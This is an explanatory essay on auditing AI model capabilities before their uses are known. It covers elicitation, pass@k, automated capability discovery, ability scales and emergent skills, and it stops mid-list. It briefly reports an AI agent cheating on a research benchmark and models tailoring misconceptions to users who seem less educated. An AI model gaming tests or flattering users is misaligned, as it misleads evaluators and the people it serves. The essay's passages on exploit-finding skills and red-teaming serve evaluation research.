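# Auditing AI capabilities before their uses are known

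## What auditing a skill before its use is known involves

A capability audit of an AI model is an organised attempt to find out what the model can do. With most software, the auditor starts from a purpose. A program that ranks job applications, for example, should rank them accurately and fairly, so the auditor tests for accuracy and fairness. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, have no such purpose. Developers train them on very broad material, and the developers, their customers and outsiders work out the uses afterwards. An auditor who wants to find a skill before anyone relies on it or abuses it therefore has to choose tests without knowing how the model will be used.

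In a well-documented case, early tests of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, missed one of its skills. OpenAI's researchers found that it failed at most multiplication. According to Gwern's essay *NN Inner Monologue*, early users discovered in July 2020 that GPT-3 could do these problems if they set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through them one step at a time. Some of these users were players of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on the model. The academic paper on this technique, now called "chain-of-thought" prompting, came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, by Matuschak's count in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*.

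In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) measured how much adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved a model's accuracy. They used a later member of the GPT-3 family and left its weights unchanged (the numbers that training adjusts, which hold whatever the model has learned). In the plain condition, they gave the model a word problem and a cue to answer. In the other condition, they added the sentence, let the model write out its working, and then fed the question and the working back in with a cue for the final answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but it did not improve on commonsense questions. They used the same sentence for every task, so it can hardly have taught the model any arithmetic.

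An audit at GPT-3's release would have needed a procedure that nobody had written down, not a cleverer choice of task, since arithmetic was already on the list of tasks. The usual method at the time was to put a few solved examples before the question, and this would not have been enough. Kojima and colleagues got only 33.8% on MultiArith with eight such examples, but 93.0% with eight examples that included the working.

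Gwern's explanation for the gap is partly speculative but makes sense. This kind of model has no working memory beyond the text it has already produced, and most human text leaves out the intermediate steps, so by default the model answers immediately and gets it wrong. Errors also compound. If each step is correct 90% of the time, all five steps of a problem are correct 59% of the time. At 99% per step, this rises to 95%.

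### How a model is made

Training begins with pretraining, in which a neural network takes in text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Repeating this over a very large body of text produces a base model. The model picks up skills that help it predict text, such as translation, arithmetic and programming, although the procedure specifies none of them.

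Developers can forecast a large model's overall prediction error quite well. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 using small models that together used about 0.1% of the final model's resources. But Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, points out that knowing this error does little to help predict when a particular skill will appear, and compares investing in a larger model to "buying a mystery box".

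A base model is awkward to use because it tends to continue an instruction rather than follow it. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to requests. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. In RL, the model produces attempts, each attempt is scored, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The scores may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

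In these later stages, developers do choose tasks, such as fixing bugs, and reward the model for doing them. But they don't choose the downstream use, the job to which somebody will eventually put the resulting skill, and the skill may extend well past the tasks that produced it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes pretraining followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning", with the aim of an assistant that behaves according to a published statement of values, which describes a character more than a job. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

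According to the news site VKTR, Anthropic has said that it did not explicitly train these skills and that they came from general gains in reasoning, coding and autonomous work. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives much the same account. Outsiders cannot easily check it because they do not have the training data. In one benchmark, the model produced 181 working exploits against a browser component, while Anthropic's flagship model of the time had produced two. Anthropic already tested for cybersecurity skills. Unlike in the GPT-3 case, the developer found the skill before general release and decided against general release because of it.

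### Capability, elicitation and teaching

A capability is what a model can do under specified conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a capability claim that omits how the testers elicited the performance is only a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by the evaluation organisation METR on certain multi-step computer tasks, where changing the testing method affected results much more than changing the model version did.

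A propensity is what a model tends to do. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, give the example of a system that can write malicious code on request but does not do so unprompted. Testing its coding skill would not reveal this tendency, and observing its unprompted behavior would not reveal the skill. In practice, the two are hard to separate. Grey and Segerie mention an AI agent that cheated on a research benchmark, which left it unclear whether the agent could have solved the problem. Bowman describes models that endorse common misconceptions more often when the user seems less educated, which lowers their scores even though their knowledge has not changed. To keep propensity out of capability tests, developers often maintain a "helpful-only" version of a model, which follows instructions and has not been trained to refuse. Anthropic used such a version for some of its Mythos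 Preview analyses.

GPT-3's arithmetic was a latent capability, a skill already encoded in the model that ordinary prompts do not reveal. Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring a model's performance on a task close to the best it can reach, and under-elicitation is a result that falls short because the procedure was poor. Teaching, by contrast, is training that adds a new skill. An auditor who teaches by accident will report a skill that the original model lacked.

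It is sometimes easy to tell whether a skill was elicited or taught. A five-word prompt cannot teach a model arithmetic, but training on a large amount of code can teach it to program. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained GPT models on 100 billion tokens of code to make Codex, a programming model. Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 test problems at the first try, while GPT-3 had solved none. Although GPT-3 could already write very simple programs, Codex's skill must have come mostly from the code, because starting with a pretrained language model made training faster but gave no better end result than starting with a fresh network. After a few hundred training examples, which fall between these two extremes, it can be hard to tell elicitation from teaching.

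### The layer of the audit that has no use to test against

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) divides audits into three layers. A governance audit examines the developer's procedures, incentives, lines of responsibility and records. A model audit examines the model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to a particular job. An application audit examines one product built on the model, and continues while people use the product.

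Model audits cover skills without a known use. Waiting for applications would leave some of these skills unexamined, because application auditors never see a skill that no product uses, even though anyone with access to the model can still use it. Mökander and colleagues also argue that developers remain responsible for risks they could reasonably foresee at the stages they control. They therefore see a false dichotomy in the objection that auditors might as well wait because harm always happens in some setting.

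Mökander and colleagues describe assessing a model apart from any intended use as "challenging but not impossible", and suggest two approaches. The auditor can examine intrinsic properties, such as whether the training data are complete and consistent. Or the auditor can test the model on many possible uses, link the results to general characteristics, and combine them using weights. The characteristics they suggest are performance, robustness to unexpected input, resistance to the extraction of training data, and truthfulness, each of which has existing benchmarks. This is a limited way to find unknown skills, because a benchmark exists only for something that somebody has already thought to measure. The scores also generalise poorly. They concede that a model can do well on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions across 38 fields, and still be untruthful in a specialised field.

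The phrase "the model" has also become less precise since 2023. Anthropic saves snapshots (checkpoints) during training and keeps different versions alongside them. Most results in the Mythos Preview card come from the final snapshot with its safeguards on, but some come from earlier snapshots or from the helpful-only version. A capability found in one of these may be absent from another, so auditors have to state which one they examined.

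### What a success proves and what a failure proves

One success proves that a model has a capability, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it lacks one. As Gwern put it, sampling "can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence". The discussion under an early forum post, *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, contains an example. The poster got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by splitting the job between two running copies, one to read off the next number and the other to keep the total, but wrote "I almost quit several times". A reader who pasted in a similar opening question got a muddled reply and asked whether there was a tutorial. Anyone who saw only the reader's attempt would have concluded that the model could not do the task.

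Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a successful test sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but no test sets an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the best possible performance. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. A different team then gave the same model a new scaffold, software that supplies a model with tools, memory or repeated attempts. With this scaffold, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

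Grey and Segerie write that tests for dangerous capabilities "establish upper bounds" and that evaluations can never definitively prove a capability absent. These statements are consistent only if "upper bound" means a best estimate under strong elicitation. A long series of varied failures to elicit a capability is some evidence that it is absent, but the strength of that evidence depends on the statistical limits of a null result, which a single score does not show.

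A success proves only that the model did the task on that occasion. The model may have guessed, or the answer may have been in its training data. Grey and Segerie describe GPT-4 decoding a simple letter-shift cipher when the shift was 3 or 5, values common in online examples, but failing with an unusual shift such as 67. An auditor who had tried only a shift of 3 would have credited the model with a general skill it did not show.

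### Counting attempts

More attempts took GPT-4 Turbo from 71% to 100%, and evaluators have a standard measure for that effect. Language models choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

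pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model is right 5% of the time on some problem, the chance of 64 failures in a row is 0.95^64, or about 4%, so pass@64 is about 96%. An auditor who samples once will very probably record a failure, even though a user who samples 64 times will almost certainly get a right answer.

That calculation works for a single problem but not for an average over many. Suppose a model scores 5% across a whole benchmark. If it has a 5% chance of solving each problem, pass@64 is 96%. If instead it always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the rest, pass@64 is still 5%. Real benchmarks lie in between. Codex solved 28.8% of its problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each, but it would have solved practically all of them with 100 samples if its chance had been 28.8% on every problem. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which the chance of a correct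 sample was 90%, 17% and 0.5%. With 100 samples, the model would almost certainly solve the first two and would have about a 39% chance of solving the third.

To estimate pass@k without repeating the whole test many times, Chen and colleagues draw n samples per problem (they use 200), count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k samples that contain no correct answer. Putting the observed success rate c/n into the simpler formula gives estimates that are too low on average. With 10 correct samples out of 200, the simpler formula gives 96% for pass@64, while the batch-counting formula gives 98%. The same 200 samples can be used to estimate pass@k for every k up to 200. In an example from the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 correct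 samples out of 200 give a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@10 of about 94%.

Pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer among the k samples. A further-tuned version of Codex produced at least one working program within 100 samples for 77.5% of problems. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the sample with the highest average probability per token, without running the tests, the figure was 44.5%. The more relevant figure for an auditor depends on the task. Someone trying to break into a computer can quickly find out whether an exploit works, but someone who wants medical advice may have no such check.

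### Somebody has to propose the task

All of these methods need a task to test. Prompting needs a request, fine-tuning needs examples, RL needs a way to score attempts, and pass@k needs a way to check answers. Before a model's uses are known, somebody has to think of the tasks, and Barnett and Thiergart count this among the limits that more thorough testing will not remove. Their example is a language model also trained on genomic data, which might identify a biological threat that no human has thought of, so no tester would know to ask about it. Writers on AI regulation call the wider difficulty the "unexpected capabilities problem".

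Lists of dangerous capabilities help auditors, but the people who write them have the same blind spots. Grey and Segerie reproduce a list of nine, ranging from cyber-offence to self-proliferation, and warn that it may favour abilities that are easy to identify or already well understood. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and for a time this was its most useful ability. According to Bowman, researchers seem to have discovered it only after training the model.

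An auditor also can't propose every possible task. Grey and Segerie cite an evaluation of AI research skills in which the human comparison group spent more than 568 hours on seven tasks, not counting the time taken to design them. With a fixed budget, a longer list of tasks leaves less effort for each, and GPT-3's arithmetic ability went unnoticed even though arithmetic was on the list.

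## Testing a model without a list of uses

An auditor who has no list of uses can have another AI model invent thousands of tasks and see which of them the model under test can do. Another way is to measure a set of the model's broad abilities and use the results to predict whether it will succeed at tasks that nobody has tried. Researchers have built tests of both kinds, and the two methods have different weaknesses.

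### A model that proposes the tasks

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), a search in which one language model, the "scientist", proposes tasks for another, the "subject". The two can be copies of the same model.

 

The scientist writes "task families", short Python programs that contain the data for two versions of a task, the instructions for the subject, and a scoring function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. If code can check the answer, the function does so. Otherwise it passes the answer to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, which decides whether the answer follows the instructions.

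The search keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!", and runs a loop:

1. The program shows the scientist one earlier family that the subject solved, with summaries of others from the archive, and asks for a new family that might reveal a surprising ability or failure.
2. The subject tries the draft. The scientist sees the result and can revise the family up to five times, to fix bugs or change the difficulty.
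3. The program finds the five most similar families in the archive, and GPT-4o decides whether the new one is "interestingly new". If it isn't, the program discards it.
4. The subject makes five attempts, reasoning step by step before each answer. A success rate of 60% counts as a pass.
5. The family enters the archive with its result, and can then serve as context for later proposals.

Because the context keeps changing, the scientist moves on from areas it has already tested and adjusts to what the subject can do, unlike a fixed benchmark. Lu and colleagues ran the loop 5,000 times for each of three pairs of models. The models included Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, and Claude Sonnet 3.5, from Anthropic.

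| Scientist | Subject | Families kept | Clusters of similar families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama3-8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

The run with GPT-4o in both roles cost $450, or about 34 cents for each family that survived the filter.

### What the search turned up

GPT-4o passed about 89% of the task families it had written for itself, based on the figures for each cluster. It passed all the families on legal drafting and on recipes, but only 54.8% of those on advanced mathematics. Llama3-8B passed 28.0% of its puzzle families, and on one logic puzzle it repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Meta released Llama3-8B after GPT-4o's training data ended, so that data cannot have included reports of Llama3-8B's weaknesses.

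GPT-4o failed some very easy tasks. It answered 10 instead of 12 when told to start from 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. It gave eight symbols when asked for the next three in a pattern of hashes and dashes.

Other showcased results are less convincing. GPT-4o had to reverse the order of the words in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, which Lu and colleagues present as a failure to follow simple instructions. But the second step had already changed "dog" to "Dog", which a case-sensitive replacement would also have left unchanged.

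Their example of surprisingly good spatial reasoning has a worse problem. The subject had to describe a solid from three views. The front view shows a square 4 units high with a triangle 3 units high on top, for a total height of 7, but the side view gives a total height of 5, so no solid fits both. GPT-4o described a pyramid, and the system recorded a success.

A third example is a 17-clue logic riddle that Lu and colleagues could not find online. The solved riddle in their appendix has 15 clues and matches the classic "zebra puzzle" almost word for word, so GPT-4o may have remembered the answer.

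Lu and colleagues chose these examples by hand because neither of the easier methods they tried worked. Crowd workers called about 37% of the results surprising, too many for their ratings to be a useful filter, and the model's predictions of what would surprise people did not match the researchers' judgement. An auditor with an archive of 1,330 families therefore still needs someone to find the few that matter.

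### How far to trust the scores

To check the automatic scoring, Lu and colleagues paid crowd workers to review tasks and answers from the GPT-4o run. The workers, who had used language models before, found 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They had at most two minutes for each task, which is little time to notice an error such as two views of a solid that disagree.

The automatic judge's scores agreed with the workers' at an F1 of 0.86. F1 combines two rates: the share of answers passed by the judge that the workers also passed, and the share of answers passed by the workers that the judge also passed. It can be high simply because most answers are right. If the workers had passed 80% of the answers, a judge that passed everything would have scored 0.89.

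More worryingly, as tasks got harder, the workers passed far fewer answers, but the automatic judge's pass rate hardly changed. The judge is therefore least reliable on hard tasks, where an auditor most needs it. It also failed some correct answers, including GPT-4o's solution to a quadratic equation.

The differences between clusters are therefore hard to interpret. GPT-4o scored 100% on dialogue, metaphors, recipes and legal drafting, where a program can rarely check the answer. It did worst on mathematics and puzzles, which usually have one right answer. GPT-4o may be better at recipes than at mathematics, but a lenient judge would produce much the same pattern.

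Chance also causes some errors. Given five attempts and a pass mark of 60%, a subject that solves a task only 30% of the time will still pass about one time in six.

### Where the search does not look

The choice of scientist changes what the search finds. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, with the same subject and novelty checker, more than twice as many families passed the filter. Many were on topics such as quantum-inspired biology, invented languages and synaesthesia. Three shorter runs with GPT-4o in both roles and different random seeds covered much the same topics as each other. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that ACD produces a stable "capability signature" of the subject, but the Sonnet result suggests that the signature depends at least partly on the scientist. Repeating a search with the same scientist will probably add little, and Lu and colleagues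 recommend using several.

After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of proposals still counted as new, so the search was still finding new tasks. But none of the 25 clusters in the GPT-4o run is about breaking into computers, the skill that made Anthropic hold back Claude Mythos Preview.

The format also excludes tasks that take an agent hours or whose results only an expert can judge. Each task must fit into a single exchange of text, with a response of at most 1,000 tokens and an immediate score of 0 or 1. The scientist may not use the internet or the file system.

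ACD also does little to elicit any one skill. It uses one style of prompt, with no tools and no further training. That prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, so it would probably have revealed GPT-3's arithmetic, but only because users had already discovered that asking for such reasoning helps.

### Later searches

Several later systems change parts of this loop. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, replace the open-ended archive with a tree. Their scientist model, OpenAI's o4-mini, divided mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities and wrote 8,529 tasks to cover them. They checked 180 tasks by hand and found that the automatic verification was right on 91.7% of them. It had wrongly accepted one task and wrongly rejected 14. Many tasks within the same capability were also very similar.

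The ACE method can save effort by choosing which capability to test next. It places capabilities on a map, with similar descriptions close together, and assumes that a model's scores change smoothly across it. Each result therefore helps predict scores on nearby capabilities, and ACE next tests the capability whose result should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. This works well for estimating a general profile, but is less suited to finding an isolated skill, because the smoothness assumption effectively rules such skills out. ACE also drops tasks whose solutions its verifier cannot confirm. Since o4-mini wrote, solved and verified the tasks, this tends to remove problems beyond its own ability.

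*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar filter in AC/DC, a system from the company Sakana AI designed to produce new models as well as new tasks. AC/DC merges existing models into new ones and makes tasks harder or easier depending on how many of the current models can solve them. Its filter removes any task that no model solves. This is sensible for model development, since many such tasks are broken, but an auditor would lose the tasks that every model failed only because the elicitation was inadequate.

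Automated searches also report patterns that do not exist. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often this happens. They studied patterns of behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English, rather than capabilities. They ran several model-driven searches and tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries. The false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false, was between about 0.4 and 0.95.

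The first remedy tested was to use half the queries for the search and half to test the claims it produces. Each claim gets an "e-value", a number that averages at most 1 if the claim is false, so a large value is evidence that the claim is true. To keep the false discovery rate below α when the search may return up to K claims, the auditor finds the largest k for which the k largest e-values are all at least K / (αk), and accepts those k claims. With α = 0.1 and K = 20, a claim accepted alone needs an e-value of at least 200, while five claims accepted together need at least 40 each.

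This brought false discoveries down to roughly the chosen level, but lost 36% of the true discoveries on average. Madras and colleagues recovered some of them with DISCO, a method that sets the threshold by the number of claims tested instead of a maximum fixed in advance. Their hardest test was whether image models could reflect visual patterns correctly. They suggest that the models running the search had less useful intuitions about such an unusual subject. If so, such searches may also do poorly at finding skills that nobody expects.

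One success is enough to prove a capability, so these statistics matter mainly for claims that a model can do a type of task reliably, which are the claims ACD's archive records. They do not help with behaviour that the search never triggers. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline with similar statistical checks, but the pipeline's findings still depend on its bank of prompts, and it may miss rare failures.

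### Comparison with people

People can also do this kind of search themselves through open-ended red-teaming, in which they try to make a model misbehave or reveal a dangerous ability. Lu and colleagues had people grade tasks but did not compare ACD with human searchers, so their results do not show which would find more.

Human testers have a version of the same problem, because somebody has to tell them what to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian et al., 2026) reviews 228 human and automated red-teaming exercises and methods. Their instructions ranged from an open invitation to make the AI behave badly to a single named risk with its own list of subcategories. The paper concludes that instructions implicitly limit the harms an exercise can reveal. This also applies to automated searches, since a person wrote their instructions too.

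In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 auditors each tried to find failures in a shopping assistant, both alone and with AI help. With help, the average success rate of their attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they explored a wider range of attacks. But the AI's suggestions could also narrow what they tried next, and the auditors often accepted its assessments and draft reports with few changes. The study covers failures in one kind of product, so it is only indirect evidence about searching for unknown skills. It does suggest that auditors should write down their own ideas before seeing the AI's.

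### Forecasting from general abilities

A search gives no direct evidence about tasks it never reaches. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to cover those tasks by describing tasks and models in the same units. An auditor can then compare a new task with a model's abilities before running the model on it.

Of the 18 scales, eleven cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, both of which can make a question harder without requiring more skill. Each scale runs from 0, where the task does not need the ability at all, to 5 or more, and each level has a written description and three sample questions. A separate number records how hard the answer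 is to guess.

GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings that five people agreed on, so it seems to apply the scales much as people do. Fifteen language models then answered the questions.

To measure one ability, such as knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues group the questions by their level on that scale. At each level they keep only questions on which no other demand is higher. Otherwise a model that failed a chemistry question because of difficult algebra would appear to know less chemistry than it does. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates, which has the form

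chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(s(d − a))),

where d is the demand, a is the model's ability and s is the steepness of the curve. When d equals a, the chance is 50%, so an ability of 4 means that the model gets about half of the level-4 questions right.

Unlike average accuracy, a model's ability score does not depend much on the mix of questions. Llama-3.1-405B, a large Meta model, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. If the test repeated its level-5 questions 500 times, accuracy would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3.

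To make the forecasts, Zhou and colleagues train a separate classifier for each model on that model's earlier successes and failures. The classifier takes a question's 19 ratings and estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model could plan the loading of a container ship so that the ship stays level after some containers come off at the next port. The auditor applies the scales to a sample problem and rates it 4 for spatial reasoning, 3 for quantitative reasoning, 3 for logical reasoning, 2 for knowledge of applied science, and no higher than 2 on any other scale. The ratings in this example are invented.

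The model has already taken the standard test. On questions where spatial reasoning was the main demand, it succeeded 96% of the time at level 1, then 86%, 57%, 23% and 6% at levels 2 to 5. The curve through these points crosses 50% at 3.2, with a steepness of 1.5. With the same steepness on the other scales, the comparison looks like this:

| Scale | Demand of the task | Ability of the model | Chance of success at that demand |
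|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | 4 | 3.2 | 23% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 3 | 4.5 | 90% |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 4.2 | 86% |
| Knowledge of applied science | 2 | 4.0 | 95% |

The model will probably fail because of spatial reasoning. Multiplying the four percentages together would be wrong, because the questions behind the 23% already included other demands of up to level 4. The trained classifier would combine the ratings into the final probability.

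The auditor can also ask what would change the forecast. If software turned the ship's hold into a simple row of weights, the spatial demand might drop to 2, where the model's chance of success is 86%. The model could then probably do the task, even though its abilities hadn't changed.

### How good the forecasts are

Zhou and colleagues scored their forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right received a higher forecast than one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They compared their classifier with one that used a numerical summary of the words in each question, and with a Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the full text.

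On new questions from familiar tasks, the demand ratings and the fine-tuned model both scored 0.84. When Zhou and colleagues held back whole tasks from the training data, the ratings scored 0.81, the fine-tuned model 0.79 and the word summary 0.74. When they held back whole benchmarks, the ratings fell to 0.75 and the other two dropped much further. Once the questions had ratings, training a classifier for one model took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model.

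An AUROC of 0.75 means that the forecast ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure three times out of four. This would help an auditor choose which of a thousand proposed tasks to run first, but it would not justify skipping a test for a dangerous skill. The new benchmarks were also collections of text questions, so predicting results on them is a much smaller step than using exam questions to predict how an agent will perform over a week of work.

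The drop on new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of hard questions. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model they tested, got 84% of the whole set right, and the best models still had a fair chance of answering level 5 questions correctly. Today's models are far stronger than o1, so measuring them would require harder questions.

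The scales do not solve under-elicitation either. Two of the 15 models, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, were not trained to follow instructions and often repeated the question instead of answering it. They got 10% and 16% of the questions right. Their low ability scores therefore reflect both missing skills and a failure to attempt the task, and an auditor could not tell from the scores how much fine-tuning would change them.

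### Whether a few abilities explain most performance

A short list of abilities can predict performance only if performance depends mostly on those abilities. Psychologists have long used factor analysis to study whether this is true of people. The method looks for a small number of hidden variables, or factors, that could produce the correlations between scores on many tests. If people who do well on one test usually do well on all the others, a single factor may account for most of the differences in their scores.

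Researchers have run the same analysis on language models, but Zhou and colleagues argue that its results are unstable because the population of models changes every few months, much faster than human populations do. They cite two analyses, made months apart, that found different factors. They avoid this problem by estimating each model's abilities from its own answers alone.

Even a strong and stable factor could miss some of what a model can do. Suppose one factor explains 81% of the variation between models on some test, and scores on it have a standard deviation of 20 points. Forecasts from the factor would typically be off by about 9 points, and for one model in twenty they would be off by more than 17. The factor could easily summarize models well in general and still miss the one model with an unusual skill. It also gives no information about a skill that none of the tests measures.

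Zhou and colleagues' results partly support the idea that a few abilities are enough. They could forecast almost as well with 11 broad ratings, or even with the six most informative ones, as with the full set. But this result comes from questions in existing benchmarks, most of which require no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds. A rating that is nearly always 0 cannot improve the forecasts much, even if the ability is important elsewhere.

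The ability profiles were uneven in two ways, and no single measure of general ability would capture both. Knowledge depended mainly on a model's size, while training to reason at length improved logical and quantitative reasoning even in small models. This training also improved the understanding of other minds, although only about 300 questions tested this. A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters got 56% of all the questions right, against 46% for an ordinary model with 11 billion.

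A model's performance can also be uneven within a single subject. In the mathematics tests that Afkanpour and colleagues ran, OpenAI's o3-mini was slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in geometry and probability, but behind it in linear algebra and differential equations.

An auditor could use the two methods together. Rating every task in an ACD archive on the 18 scales would show which combinations of demands the search covered poorly, and the auditor could then ask the scientist model for tasks that fill those gaps. The auditor could also use the ability profile to choose which results to recheck. If the tested model succeeds at a task despite a low predicted chance of success, either the scoring is wrong or the model has a skill that the profile missed.

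## Detecting skills while they form during pretraining

An automated search or an ability profile describes a model that already exists. A developer can start auditing earlier by testing the checkpoints it saves during pretraining. A test might detect a skill before training ends, and a good forecast might warn of a skill that no checkpoint has yet.

### Why loss is easier to predict than skill

During pretraining, developers mostly watch the loss. The loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and developers average it over a large amount of text. This average falls smoothly during training, which makes it easy to forecast, but it hides individual skills. If a model suddenly learns three-digit addition, its loss on sums drops sharply, but the overall curve barely moves because sums are a tiny share of the text.

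*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In the GPT-3 family, accuracy on simple arithmetic stayed near zero as the models grew, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture might be the reason. PaLM, a much larger Google model with the same general type of architecture, later did better than chance.

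Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that coarse scoring creates many of these jumps. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right independently with probability p. The whole answer is then right with probability p^5. As p rises from 40% to 60%, 80% and 100%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 1% to 8%, 33% and 100%, while the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 3 to 2, 1 and 0. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

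An auditor can therefore record the probability each checkpoint assigns to the right answer, and may see progress well before any checkpoint passes the test. These probabilities do not show when a checkpoint will pass. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that small models improved on this measure while their accuracy stayed flat, but this did not help them predict the jump in accuracy. For some skills, accuracy is also the measure that matters, since an exploit with one wrong character usually fails.

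*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces another part of the problem to the wrong answers in multiple-choice tests. A small model might give the right option a probability of 2% and the best wrong option 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The right answer is twice as probable in the larger model, but that model gets the question wrong. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. The right answer's probability relative to the other options had a correlation that high for only 40%.

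Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that task performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of the cases they reanalysed. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same pretraining loss have similar capabilities, even if their size or architecture differs, as long as the pretraining data stay the same.

### The part that chance plays

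Some sudden jumps in ability still appear under finer scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's starting weights and the order of its data. The task was to add numbers longer than any in the training data. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to do this and one that had not. The groups remained visible when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous error score. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Someone who trained only one model at each size could therefore have seen a sudden jump, at a size that depended partly on chance.

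The point in training at which a skill appears can also vary between runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints. Some of the smaller models never succeeded at a simple repetition task. All the models with 160 million or more parameters did, but at different points in training. Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed very small and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints.

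Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, from the first successful checkpoint and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint already had most of what the task requires. An auditor could not run this test before the skill appears, because the patterns come from the later checkpoint. The test is also hard to classify as either elicitation or teaching, since the patch supplies something the earlier model had not yet learned.

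### Skills that ordinary prompts miss

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) looked for skills that a checkpoint has but does not show. They trained small image generators on 32-by-32-pixel pictures of single objects. The training pictures included large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. A model that can draw a small blue circle must have learned to vary colour and size separately. Classifiers checked the colour and size of the object in each generated picture.

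The generators took numbers rather than words as prompts. Park and colleagues asked checkpoints for a small blue circle in three ways:

- A plain prompt used the same kind of numbers as in training.
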